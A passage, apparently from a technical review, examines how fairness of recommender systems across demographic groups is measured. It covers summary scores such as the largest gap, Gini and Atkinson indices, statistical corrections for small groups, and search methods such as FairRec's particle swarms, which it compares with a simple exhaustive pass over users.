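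Which system is better depends on why the older users' histories are narrow. A serves them well if their tastes are narrow, but if earlier recommendations offered them little else, A keeps limiting what they see. The histories look the same in both cases, so the operator needs other evidence, such as what people find through search. It could also show a random half of the older users more varied lists for a while and see whether they choose the additional items.

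*Alleviating User-Sensitive bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (2025) compares FairGENRec, a new method that reduces the influence of gender, with an earlier recommender on MovieLens. FairGENRec recommended fewer comedies and dramas, though these remained the most common genres, and showed women more thrillers and horror films. This could correct a stereotype or move the lists away from what many women want. Counting genres can't show which of these happened, but checking whether women choose the added films could.

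How much diversity matters also depends on the purpose of the service. Someone who hears only baroque organ music misses little that they care about, but someone who sees only one party's news may be less able to judge an election. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) therefore supplements the usual diversity scores with measures of what a news service ought to show, including one for alternative voices.

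A minimum level of diversity could combine the two standards. Logé proposes that every user's nILLD should reach a threshold α, which protects individuals whose low diversity a group average would hide. Above the threshold, the system could still match each person's own range. In the example, a minimum intra-list diversity of 0.55 would raise system A's lists for older users from 0.50 to 0.55 and leave younger users' lists at 0.80. The remaining gap of 0.25 would be acceptable under this rule. Logé has not tested the proposal and leaves the value of α to future experiments, noting that too high a threshold would make the lists less personal.

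Any rule that increases variety may harm some users more than others. Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tested two algorithms that increase the variety of items recommended across all users. As this aggregate diversity rose, the disparity between users also rose. An operator who sets a minimum level of variety should therefore check how much recommendation quality each group loses.

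## From group averages to one unfairness score

A FairRec test of one model on MovieLens can produce 294 group averages for each of five measures. To compare models or check whether a change has made a model fairer, testers usually reduce the averages for each measure to one unfairness score. The way they calculate this score affects which model looks fairest, and chance can raise the score when groups are small.

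### The largest gap

Guo and colleagues average a measure M over the users in each group. The unfairness score is the largest difference between any two of these averages:

UF = max |average M of group i − average M of group j|, over all pairs of groups

The unfairness score is the highest group average minus the lowest, and FairRec uses a search algorithm to find these two groups. The score is easy to interpret because it has the same units as the measure being averaged. It also gives full weight to the worst-served group, even if that group is small.

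However, the score ignores every group between the two extremes. Suppose 100 groups score 0.40, one scores 0.60 and one scores 0.20. The largest gap is 0.40. If recommendations got worse for 50 of the 100 groups and their scores fell to 0.20, the largest gap would still be 0.40.

### Alternatives to the largest gap

*Stairway to Fairness* compares the largest gap with other ways of summarising group averages, and Rampisela gives the formulas. Five of them are:

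- The worst-quarter average is the mean of the group averages at or below the first quartile. It is the only one of the five for which higher is better.
- The standard deviation measures how far the group averages typically lie from their mean.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.
- The Gini index, applied earlier to items, can also show how unevenly quality is spread over groups. It is Σ(2j − N − 1)x_j / (N Σ x_j), where x_1 to x_N are the group averages in ascending order.
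- The Atkinson index comes from research on income inequality. A common version is 1 − (average of √x)² / (average of x). The square root makes it more sensitive to differences among low scores than among high ones.

The coefficient of variation, the Gini index and the Atkinson index all divide by the mean. The effect is easiest to see with four invented groups of equal size:

| | System A | System B: half of A's scores | System C: A's scores minus 0.10 |
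|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Largest gap | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Gini index | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Atkinson index | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Worst-quarter average | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

System B is the fairest when measured by the largest gap or the standard deviation, although it serves every group worse than A does. A and B are equally fair under the measures that divide by the mean. C is less fair than A under those measures, because a loss of 0.10 is proportionally larger for a group that had only 0.20.

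The same disagreement appears in real results. *Stairway to Fairness* reports these NDCG scores for two language models that recommended music to 29 groups of Last.fm users:

| | GLM-4-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 0.463 | 0.198 |
| Largest gap | 0.604 | 0.331 |
| Standard deviation | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.309 | 0.545 |
| Gini index | 0.139 | 0.298 |
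| Atkinson index | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Worst-quarter average | 0.273 | 0.043 |

Qwen has a smaller gap and standard deviation than GLM, but its worst-served quarter of groups averages less than a sixth of GLM's score. A tester who reported only the largest gap would recommend Qwen, which is worse for the people the test is meant to protect. Reporting the worst-quarter average and the overall average alongside the gap prevents this mistake.

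Dividing by the mean also has drawbacks. When the mean is close to zero, tiny differences produce very high scores. The method also does not work for measures that can be negative, such as the signed difference in popularity between a recommendation list and a user's history.

### How the score grows as attributes are added

The AUC gap on MovieLens grew sharply when Guo and colleagues split the same users by more attributes, and the other measures follow the same pattern. The results for Wide&Deep are:

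| Attributes | Possible groups | AUC | MRR | NDCG | Popularity alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0163 | 0.0063 | 0.0034 |
| Gender, age | 14 | 0.0324 | 0.0998 | 0.0332 | 0.0137 |
| Gender, age, occupation | 294 | 0.2537 | 0.4819 | 0.1719 | 0.0601 |

The MRR gap grows about 30-fold and the AUC gap about 120-fold when the test covers all three attributes instead of gender alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that considering more attributes reveals more serious unfairness.

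That may be true, but adding a meaningless attribute would also tend to raise the score. For example, splitting users by whether their account number is odd or even would almost certainly raise it. A group's average always lies between the lowest and highest averages of its subgroups, so splitting groups can widen the largest gap but never narrow it.

The BlackFriday results seem to contain an exception:

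| Attributes | Possible groups | AUC | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.0096 | 0.0345 |
| + age | 14 | 0.0456 | 0.1086 |
| + type of city | 42 | 0.0670 | 0.1864 |
| + years in the city | 210 | 0.2019 | 0.6136 |
| + marital status | 420 | 0.2969 | 0.6611 |
| + occupation | 8,820 | 0.2473 | 0.8154 |

The AUC gap falls when users are also split by occupation. If the software averages over users as in the formula, this can only happen because the test left out some of the small groups created by that split. FairRec has a minimum group size, and its value strongly affects the results.

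### How much of the growth is chance

The average for a group of 25 people depends partly on which people happen to be in the data and which film each of them watched last. The following calculation shows how large a gap between group averages this can produce. It assumes that a recommender serves all groups equally well, that there are 200 groups of 25 users, and that individual reciprocal ranks have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for a score between 0 and 1.

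The standard error of each group average is then 0.35/√25, or 0.07. Among 200 averages with bell-shaped errors, the highest will be about 2.75 standard errors above the true value and the lowest about 2.75 below it. The expected gap between the highest and lowest averages is therefore 5.5 × 0.07, or about 0.38, even though no group is at a disadvantage.

The same assumptions about users give the following figures for the three ways of grouping MovieLens users. For gender and age combined, the calculation assumes 14 groups of equal size.

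| Grouping | Groups in the calculation | Expected MRR gap from chance alone | Reported MRR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4,331 men and 1,709 women | 0.008 | 0.0163 |
| Gender, age | 14 groups of 431 | 0.057 | 0.0998 |
| Gender, age, occupation | 200 groups of 25 | 0.38 | 0.4819 |

Chance alone would make the score grow about as steeply as it did in the experiment, so the growth is weak evidence that intersectional groups face more serious unfairness.

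The reported gaps may still be real. All three are larger than the gaps expected from chance, and the true spread between users may be smaller than 0.35. But real groups differ in size, which increases the effect of chance. If half of the 200 groups had 10 members and the other half had 40, the expected gap would rise from 0.38 to about 0.56, which is larger than the gap the experiment found. A tester needs the individual scores to find out how much of a gap is real.

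### Why summaries exaggerate differences

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied this problem for models in general. They examined six summaries, including the largest gap, the variance and the largest deviation from the average. All six are biased upwards, meaning that on average they overstate the differences between groups.

For the variance, the square of the standard deviation, they derive the exact size of the bias:

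expected variance of the measured averages = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

The second term is never negative and is largest when groups are small. Random errors push some group averages up and others down, and both show up as disparity in a summary of differences.

Lum and colleagues checked the other summaries by simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between five and 150 groups, set each group's true accuracy, and drew random results 1,000 times. All the summaries overestimated the differences between groups, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. This can mislead a developer deciding which attribute to work on first. If a model's accuracy varies equally by age and by language, but the data have 15 age groups and 40 languages, language will tend to look like the bigger problem. The developer might then make the model less accurate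 for everyone by retraining it to remove a disparity that doesn't exist.

### Correcting the variance

Because the size of the bias is known for the variance, a tester can subtract it:

corrected variance = variance of the group averages − average squared standard error

Statisticians have used this estimator since the 1950s, and researchers still use it to combine the results of many studies. In the example with 200 groups of 25, the average squared standard error is 0.0049. If the true standard deviation between groups is 0.05, the measured variance will be about 0.0025 + 0.0049 = 0.0074. Without the correction, the standard deviation appears to be 0.086. Subtracting 0.0049 from the measured variance before taking the square root gives 0.05.

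The corrected variance can be negative by chance, and Lum and colleagues then set it to zero. The method needs a standard error for every group, so it cannot handle groups of one person. The largest gap, which FairRec reports, has no equally simple correction, so a tester who wants a corrected score has to report a different summary.

A corrected score still needs an interval to show its uncertainty. Testers often use the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from each group's own members, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. Lum and colleagues found that this fails badly here, because the original averages already contain random error and resampling adds about the same amount again. The tester therefore has to subtract about twice as much from each bootstrap result. If s² is the variance between users in a group of n people, the amount for that group is 2s²/n − s²/n²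 instead of s²/n.

The simulations used 100 groups, with either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. An interval calculated at the 95% level should contain the true variance in about 95% of cases:

| | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group sizes, no true differences | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal group sizes, no true differences | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal group sizes, true differences | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
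| Unequal group sizes, true differences | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups truly had the same accuracy, the uncorrected intervals never included zero. A tester would have found "significant" unfairness every time.

Lum and colleagues then trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, using census records of 48,842 people. They compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it correctly identified, across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences by race and age. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal true positive rates across groups. The model could still be unfair, because the intervals also included many other values.

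### Checking a reported gap

The simplest way to check whether chance could explain FairRec's largest gap is to shuffle the users. The tester keeps the group sizes fixed, assigns the users' scores to groups at random, and records the largest gap. Repeating this 1,000 times shows the range of gaps that chance produces with the real scores and group sizes, without any assumption about the spread of the scores. If the gap of 0.4819 on MovieLens exceeded 95% of the shuffled gaps, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. The check takes little computation because the recommender doesn't have to produce new lists.

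A shuffle can show that some differences exist, but not that the two groups at the extremes are the best and worst served. To test that, the tester can randomly split each group's users into two halves, pick the extreme groups using the first half, and measure the gap between the same groups in the second. With 200 groups of 25 users and no true differences, the gap would be about 0.55 in the first half and zero on average in the second, while a real gap between the chosen groups would also appear in the second half.

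The second half of a single group contains only about 12 people, so the result for one pair of groups would be uncertain by almost 0.3 in either direction. Comparing the ten highest groups with the ten lowest reduces this uncertainty to about 0.09. The operator of a live service can also repeat the test on next month's data to see whether the same groups rank lowest.

### Minimum group sizes

Many testers avoid the noisiest averages by leaving out small groups. Guo and colleagues exclude groups with fewer than "0.001 percent" of the users. Taken literally, this rule would do nothing on MovieLens, where 0.001% of the users is 0.06 of a person. If the number is a fraction instead, the minimum is 0.1% of the users:

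| Data set | Users | Minimum if 0.001 is a percentage | Minimum if 0.001 is a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 6,040 | 0.06 | 6 |
| BlackFriday | 5,889 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Amazon | 175,878 | 1.8 | 176 |
| LFM360K | 260,000 | 2.6 | 260 |

The published results clearly support reading the minimum group size as a fraction. With a minimum of 2.6 users, the music data would contain many groups of three. In some of these, every listener's held-back item would rank first, and in others none would appear on the list, so the largest MRR gap would be about 1. The published gaps are between 0.20 and 0.22. The fall in the BlackFriday AUC gap also makes sense only if the rule removed some groups.

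A comparison method in the same experiments, TestSGD, uses higher cut-offs that Guo and colleagues also describe as percentages. A literal cut-off of 0.01% would again remove nothing from MovieLens, but the AUC gap fell from 0.2537 to 0.0683. Reading all the cut-offs as fractions gives these results for Wide&Deep with every attribute included:

| Data set | Smallest group included | AUC gap | MRR gap |
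|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 7 | 0.2537 | 0.4819 |
| MovieLens | 31 | 0.0861 | 0.2229 |
| MovieLens | 61 | 0.0683 | 0.1978 |
| BlackFriday | 6 | 0.2473 | 0.8154 |
| BlackFriday | 12 | 0.2242 | 0.4728 |
| BlackFriday | 30 | 0.0253 | 0.0296 |

More than half of the MRR gap on MovieLens comes from groups of 30 people or fewer. On BlackFriday, almost all of it comes from groups of fewer than 30. This would happen if chance produced much of the gap, but also if the recommender served small groups badly, because the cut-off removes those groups from the test.

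Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people. The rule can also exclude far more groups than necessary. With a minimum of 260 listeners, the test can include at most 1,000 of LFM360K's 53,058 possible groups. It would leave out a group of 200 women of the same age from one country, although 200 people are enough for a fairly precise average.

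The minimum group size makes more sense as a number of people than as a share of the users, because the precision of an average depends on how many people are in the group. With a standard deviation of 0.35 between users, the 95% interval around a group's MRR is ±0.26 for seven people, ±0.14 for 25 and ±0.04 for 260. A tester who wants to know each average to within 0.10 needs about 47 people per group.

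Testers can also merge categories, for example by combining 21 occupations into a few broad ones, though this can hide a problem that affects only one occupation. Random-effects models, which Lum and colleagues mention as an alternative, keep every group but move uncertain averages closer to the overall mean. If the true standard deviation between groups is 0.05, such a model would move the estimate for a group of 25 people from 0.20 below the mean to about 0.07 below it. Groups too small for any of these methods can still appear in the report with their intervals, so readers can see that the test couldn't assess them.

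### Equal groups and unequal individuals

*Stairway to Fairness* also examines how much inequality group averages hide, by applying the same summaries to groups and to individuals. It uses three data sets and keeps a later period of each for testing:

| | MovieLens (films) | JobRec (job applications) | LFM-1B (music) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test users | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Attributes | gender, age, working or not | degree, years of experience, field of study | gender, age, continent |
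| Groups with at least one user | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| Smallest and largest group | 2 and 279 | 1 and 70 | 1 and 4,260 |
| Median group size | 31 | 7 | 59 |

Four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters served as recommenders: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B and Ministral-8B. Each prompt contained up to ten items from the user's history and up to ten later choices as examples of good recommendations. The models had to generate ten item names instead of choosing from a list of candidates. A recommendation counted as correct if its text closely matched the name of an item the user chose in the test period.

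The researchers ran every model with two kinds of prompt. One contained only the user's history, and the other also stated all three attributes, for example that the user had a bachelor's degree in biology and ten years of experience. Adding the attributes made little difference to quality or fairness in most cases. The main exception was Ministral on LFM-1B, where it lowered NDCG from 0.310 to 0.208 and raised the Gini index between groups from 0.285 to 0.358. The researchers suggest that relatively strong gender bias in the model may be responsible, but they did not test this.

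Ministral's largest gap on MovieLens also rose, from 0.290 to 0.500, but the smallest group had only two people, so a few changed recommendations could have caused this. With the attributes in the prompt, Llama's average NDCG on JobRec was only 0.012, yet its largest gap was 0.500. A group of one person could produce this gap if the only job that person applied for was third on their list.

The study also reports the F-statistic, which helps separate real differences from chance. It divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, taking account of group size, and should be around 1 if the groups do not truly differ. On MovieLens, it ranges from 0.47 to 1.65 across the eight combinations of model and prompt. Significance at the 5% level requires about 1.8, so none of the differences between the 12 groups is statistically significant, even though the largest gaps range from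 0.19 to 0.50. On LFM-1B, all eight values are between 1.8 and 4.4, above the required 1.5. The test assumes bell-shaped scores, which these are not, but the LFM-1B result is still fairly convincing because it covers 16,611 listeners.

Individuals differed much more than groups did. These are the Gini scores for GLM-4-9B without attributes in the prompt:

| | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals | Users with no correct recommendation |
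|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.130 | 0.705 | 62% |
| JobRec | 0.828 | 0.956 | 95% |
| LFM-1B | 0.162 | 0.462 | 34% |

On MovieLens and LFM-1B, groups look fairly equal even though there is a lot of inequality among individuals. Inequality within groups was almost as high as inequality among all individuals, however the researchers formed the groups. They therefore recommend reporting individual and within-group fairness alongside the gaps between groups.

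Some of this contrast comes from how the test works. If 62% of users score zero, the Gini index between individuals cannot be lower than 0.62. Even if a recommender gave everyone the same 38% chance of a correct recommendation, chance alone would make the individual scores look highly unequal. Averaging over a group cancels out much of this random variation. To find out whether the system persistently fails certain people, a tester would have to check whether the same users score low again in another period.

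The study also tested whether individual scores could replace group scores when demographic data are missing. For both the Gini and the Atkinson index, the system fairest to individuals was also fairest to groups on all three data sets. However, these systems also had the highest average NDCG or tied for it, and both indices divide by the mean, so the agreement may largely reflect accuracy. Across all eight combinations, no individual measure ranked the systems similarly enough to any group measure to replace it.

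### Comparing people with similar histories

Individuals can receive recommendations of different quality for good reasons, such as having more or less recorded history. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, therefore compare mainly people with similar histories. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness or PUF, is an average over all pairs of users:

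PUF = average of similarity(u, v) × |quality for u − quality for v|

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how much two users' past choices overlap. If one user's recommendations score 0.8 and another's score 0.2, the pair contributes 0.54 when their similarity is 0.9 but only 0.06 when it is 0.1. Like FairRec's diversity formula, the printed formula counts each pair twice, so it would give twice this average.

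Rampisela and colleagues compared PUF with existing measures on four data sets and seven recommenders. In one experiment, they first gave every user relevant items and then replaced the lists of 10% of users at a time with irrelevant ones. They expected unfairness to peak when half of the users had irrelevant lists and to fall again after that. PUF and the standard deviation behaved this way, but the Gini index kept rising. A simplified version, in which each list scores either 1 or 0, shows why:

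| Users with irrelevant lists | Standard deviation | Average difference between two users | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

Rampisela and colleagues consider it undesirable that the Gini index follows the fall in overall quality. But one could reasonably hold that a service is less fair when a tenth of its users get all the good recommendations than when half do. The standard deviation and PUF give the same score whether a minority of a given size is privileged or neglected.

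The choice of measure can change which recommender is rated fairer. On a data set of short videos, the recommender I-KNN had an average NDCG of 0.009, compared with 0.038 for a neural network called NCL. PUF and the standard deviation rated I-KNN as fairer because it gave almost everyone poor recommendations. The Gini index rated NCL as fairer. On three of the four data sets, PUF strongly tended to rank more accurate recommenders as less fair, so it needs to be reported with a measure of overall quality.

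PUF requires no demographic data, but it can miss a demographic gap. Suppose half of the users are women who all score 0.30 and the other half are men who all score 0.50. If the similarity between a woman and a man is typically 0.5, PUF is 0.05. If it is typically only 0.1, PUF falls to 0.01, although the gap is still 0.20. Like a comparison of equally active users, PUF can also hide a difference that earlier recommendations caused.

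## Searching for the worst-served groups

FairRec's unfairness score depends on only two groups, the one with the highest average and the one with the lowest. Finding them is easy among 14 groups but looks much harder among the 53,058 in the LFM360K music data. Ten attributes with five values each give 9.8 million combinations, and Guo and colleagues expect real services to have millions of groups. They therefore treat the task as a search, in which a program tests some groups and uses the results to choose which to test next.

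### Two methods for comparison

Guo and colleagues compare FairRec with two earlier tools for testing classifiers, Themis and TestSGD, which they adapted to recommenders.

Themis comes from the 2017 paper by Galhotra and colleagues that introduced fairness testing. To test loan software for racial bias, it fixes the applicant's race, fills in random values for everything else, such as income and savings, and counts how often the software approves the loan. It does this for each race and reports the highest approval rate minus the lowest, which is the same kind of score as FairRec's. It stops generating applicants for a group once the margin of error is small enough:

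margin of error = z × √(p(1 − p)/r)

Here p is the share of approvals so far, r is the number of applicants tried, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the software approves 30% of a group, testing about 323 applicants reduces the margin of error to five percentage points.

Themis also saves work by skipping some combinations of attributes. Adding an attribute can never reduce the largest gap, so if the gap for race alone exceeds the tester's threshold, the gap for race combined with age must exceed it too. Galhotra and colleagues report that skipping such combinations made the set of tests 100 to 1,000 times smaller on average.

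The version of Themis in the FairRec experiments calculates the average for every group, without random applicants or skipping. Guo and colleagues use only a service's real users because they want to find discrimination against those users. This version always finds the largest gap in the data, so it is a good standard for accuracy, but its running time is little evidence of how fast the original tool runs.

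TestSGD also lost most of its features in the adaptation. The original, described in *TESTSGD* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), defines groups by rules such as "male, White and aged 40 to 59". A rule can cover several neighbouring age intervals or several races, and a set of rules can leave out an attribute. The tool keeps only groups with at least 5% of the training data and compares each one with everyone else. For example, a model trained on census records predicted a high income for 28.3% of White men aged 40 to 59 and for 9.1% of everyone else, a gap of 19.2 percentage points.

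In the FairRec experiments, TestSGD drops every group below a chosen share of the users, then compares all the remaining groups with each other. It often misses the largest gap because of this cut-off.

### FairRec's two swarms

FairRec uses particle swarm optimization, a method based on simulations of flocking birds. Each particle is one candidate answer. The program moves it step by step toward the best position it has had and the best position of any particle in the swarm.

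In FairRec, a position is a demographic group, with one coordinate for each attribute. Guo and colleagues give the example of (0, 30, 9), which stands for male doctors aged 30, because 0 is the code for men and 9 is the code for doctors. The search has five steps:

1. The program counts how common each value of each attribute is and draws the starting positions in the same proportions. If 40% of the users are women, about 40% of the particles start at groups of women.
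2. It creates two swarms, one to look for the highest group average and one to look for the lowest.
3. In each round, it moves every particle, calculates the average for the group at the new position, and updates the best positions.
4. It saves each average in a shared store. If another particle reaches the same group later, the program looks up the result instead of calculating it again.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it subtracts the lowest average in the store from the highest.

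Guo and colleagues call the search "double-ended" because it uses two swarms, one looking for the group with the lowest average and the other for the group with the highest. The first finds the worst-served group for recommendation quality and diversity, and the second finds it for popularity mismatch, where lower is better.

The starting positions matter because the minimum group size rules out more than 98% of the possible LFM360K groups, so a position chosen at random would rarely be usable. Drawing positions from the real distribution puts more particles in groups with many users.

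The program draws each attribute separately. If 20% of users are aged 18 to 24 and 5% are retired, about 1% of the particles will start at the group of retired people aged 18 to 24, even if the data contain no such users. Picking users at random and starting at their groups would be simpler, and every starting group would then have at least one member.

The published pseudocode also seems to contain a slip. It empties the shared store at the start of every round, so the final result would cover only the last round. The paper's text describes a store that covers the whole search, which is the only version that makes sense.

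### One update by hand

The program calculates how far to move a particle separately for each attribute:

V = α × |C − P| × φ + c₁ × r₁ × (Pbest − P) + c₂ × r₂ × (Gbest − P)

new position = P + V

P is the particle's current position, Pbest is the best position it has had, and Gbest is the best position found by its swarm. The formula adds up three movements:

- The first term is a small random drift, which helps a particle leave a group that is extreme compared with its neighbours but not overall. φ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and α is 0.09. Guo and colleagues don't define C. In similar methods it is the average of all the particles' best positions.
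- The second term moves the particle toward its own best position. c₁ is 2 and r₁ is a random number between 0 and 1.
- The third term moves it toward the swarm's best position, with c₂ also 2 and r₂ another random number.

Suppose a particle in the swarm looking for the lowest MRR on MovieLens is at (0, 2, 9), which means men in the third age band with occupation 9. In this invented example, φ is 1, r₁ is 0.3 and r₂ is 0.1 for all three attributes:

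| | Gender | Age band | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Particle's best position | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Swarm's best position | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Random drift (0.09 × distance from C) | 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.18 |
| Move toward the particle's best (0.6 × difference) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Move toward the swarm's best (0.2 × difference) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| New position | 0.245 | 3.935 | 10.78 |
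| Rounded | 0 | 4 | 11 |

The particle's position now represents men in the fifth age band with occupation 11. If this group isn't in the store yet, the program averages its members' scores. Suppose the average is 0.21, the particle's previous lowest was 0.24, and the swarm's lowest is 0.19. The new group then becomes the particle's best position, and the swarm's best stays the same.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. Moving from the third age band toward the fifth makes sense if people of similar ages get similar recommendations. But occupation 11 lies between occupations 9 and 14 only because someone numbered them that way. If a data set numbers countries alphabetically, Norway is next to Oman, but a low average for Norwegians is no reason to expect one for Omanis. For attributes like these, the search may do little better than picking groups at random. A tester can check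 how much the numbering matters by shuffling the codes and running the search again.

### How close the search gets

Guo and colleagues define accuracy as the gap a method finds divided by the gap from trying every group. For Wide&Deep on MovieLens, FairRec found an MRR gap of 0.4603 when the true maximum was 0.4819, which is an accuracy of 95.5%. The table shows the average accuracy over all models and measures, and the running times for Wide&Deep:

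| Data set | FairRec's accuracy | Time to try every group | FairRec's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 95.27% | 141 s | 87 s |
| LFM360K | 97.37% | 16,276 s | 2,121 s |
| BlackFriday | 92.38% | 174 s | 79 s |
| Amazon | 92.83% | 1,270 s | 784 s |

FairRec saved the most time on LFM360K, where it took 35 minutes instead of four and a half hours. It saved much less on MovieLens, where it needed about 85% of the full time for two of the four models.

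Accuracy varies more than the averages show. The lowest figure is 83%, for the diversity of DCN's recommendations on BlackFriday. Each figure is also an average of five runs, so a tester who runs the search once could get a less accurate result. For example, a search that finds the true gap in four runs and only three quarters of it in the fifth has an average accuracy of 95%.

The definition also doesn't measure whether the search found the right groups. If the lowest group averages 0.20 and a completely different group averages 0.21, reporting the second instead of the first hardly affects the accuracy, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which group to help.

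FairRec clearly improves on an ordinary particle swarm. The gaps it found were larger by 4.9% on MovieLens, 9.35% on Amazon, 22.3% on BlackFriday and 103% on LFM360K, while the running time rose by 11% on average. The larger gaps fit Guo and colleagues' explanation that users are spread thinly over the possible groups and FairRec starts where they are concentrated.

In another experiment, every method had to stop after a fixed time:

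time = 0.005 × (number of users + number of groups)

If this counts all possible groups and gives the time in seconds, the limit is 32 seconds for MovieLens, 74 for BlackFriday, 884 for Amazon and 1,565 for LFM360K. The method designed to try every group can test only some of them in that time. For Wide&Deep on MovieLens, it found an MRR gap of 0.2158, which is 45% of the true maximum, while FairRec found a gap of 0.3478, or 72%.

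By a count of the published results, FairRec found the largest gap in 59 of the 80 comparisons. It did best on LFM360K, where it found the largest gap in 19 of 20. On Amazon it did so in only ten and tied in one, even though the time limit there was longer than its normal running time. Checking only part of the list of groups can work fairly well when there are only 1,000 groups.

### Looking for the next-worst groups

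A search for the two extremes can miss other disadvantaged groups. Suppose retired women have the lowest average and young farmers have the second lowest. As the swarm moves toward retired women, it may never test young farmers. FairRec can report as many disadvantaged groups as the tester asks for, but only from those the particles visited.

In *No Bias Left Behind*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for both the most disadvantaged group and "suboptimal disadvantaged groups", their term for groups that are badly served but not the worst served. They argue that ignoring these groups risks letting the feedback loop increase their disadvantage.

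Their tool, FairAS, uses adaptive sampling instead of a swarm. In adaptive sampling, earlier results determine what a program samples next. Wu and colleagues cite two earlier examples from software testing, Baital and LS-Sampling, which choose the configurations to test in programs with many options. Both try to cover as many combinations of a few option values as possible with few tests.

The same idea suits demographic groups. BlackFriday has 8,820 possible groups but only 534 pairs of attribute values, such as "female and married" or "aged 18 to 25 and living in a large city". Each group covers 15 pairs, so a tester could cover every pair by testing a small fraction of the groups. If several groups with the same pair scored badly, the tester could then examine other groups that share it. This works even if the values have no meaningful order.

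Wu and colleagues tested FairAS on four deep recommenders and six data sets. On average, it was 19.2% better than FairRec at identifying the most disadvantaged groups and took 43.07% less time. They also report that the additional groups FairAS found help engineers make a system fairer.

The 19.2% figure is hard to reconcile with FairRec's published accuracy. If FairRec finds 92% to 97% of the true gap, a perfect method could find a gap only 3% to 8% larger on the same data. FairRec may have done worse on the additional data sets or with other settings, or Wu and colleagues may have measured success differently.

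### When a search is needed

Because FairRec's groups don't overlap, a tester who has a score for every user can calculate all the group averages in a single pass over the users:

1. For each user, add the score to a running total for that user's group and add one to the group's count.
2. Divide each total by its count.
3. Remove the groups that are too small and sort the rest.

On LFM360K, this takes 260,000 additions per measure, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a second. The number of possible groups hardly matters, because empty groups never enter the table. The result is exact and includes the next-worst groups that FairAS looks for. The tester also has everyone's individual scores, which are needed to check whether chance could explain the gap. A search that scores only the groups it visits can't provide these for everyone.

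The pass works for any measure that averages over users, which all five of FairRec's measures do by definition. Some programs instead calculate one AUC from all the predictions for a group. For those programs, the tester would have to collect the predictions by group but would still not need a search.

The minimum group size of 0.1% of users shrinks the problem further, since at most 1,000 groups can qualify no matter how many attributes there are. The tester can find the qualifying groups by counting users before the recommender produces any lists.

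Trying every group on LFM360K took four and a half hours, which is surprising because the method has to score each user only once. Some of the time may have gone into finding each group's members. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of users from 20,000 to 100,000 and groups from 10,000 to 40,000, the time for DCN rose from 756 to 9,768 seconds. The time rose 13-fold while users multiplied by groups rose 20-fold, although they describe the growth as exponential. A program that rescans the whole list of users for each group could easily show this kind of growth, and the single pass would avoid it.

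The Amazon results also suggest that the timings depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the programs. TestSGD with its lowest cut-off took 21% to 25% longer than the version of Themis that tries every group, even though TestSGD calculates averages for only some of them. FairRec was faster than the other programs that Guo and colleagues tested, but this doesn't show that a search is faster than a well-written exhaustive test.

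On small data sets, the search may not reduce the number of groups to test. For MovieLens and Amazon, Guo and colleagues recommend five to ten rounds, with 10% to 20% as many particles as there are groups. If each swarm has that many particles, as the pseudocode suggests, the search makes between one and four visits per group. Many of these are repeat visits that reuse stored results, but testing every group in turn would be simpler and would miss none. For complex cases, they recommend 15 to 20 rounds, with 0.2% to 0.5% as many particles as groups. On the same assumption, this limits the visits to between 6% and 20% of the number of groups.

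### The cost that remains

A search can save time by producing fewer recommendations. Testing everyone in LFM360K on 50 candidate items requires 13 million predictions, or about two minutes for a model that makes 100,000 predictions per second. Ranking the full catalogue of 140,000 tracks for everyone would require 36.4 billion predictions, or about four days at the same speed. If a search could find the worst-served groups after producing lists for a tenth of the users, it would save most of that time.

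Sampling users within each group is often a simpler way to reduce the number of recommendation lists needed. Estimating MRR to within 0.10 takes 47 people per group, as calculated earlier, so even with 1,000 eligible groups the tester would need lists for at most 47,000 listeners, or 18% of the total.

The operator of a live service may not need to generate recommendation lists for testing, because the system already produces them for its users every day. If the operator records each list and what the user chose from it, it can compute the group averages in one pass over those records. Guo and colleagues consider exhaustive testing impractical for services with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but such a pass is routine work for a company that trains a model on the same data.

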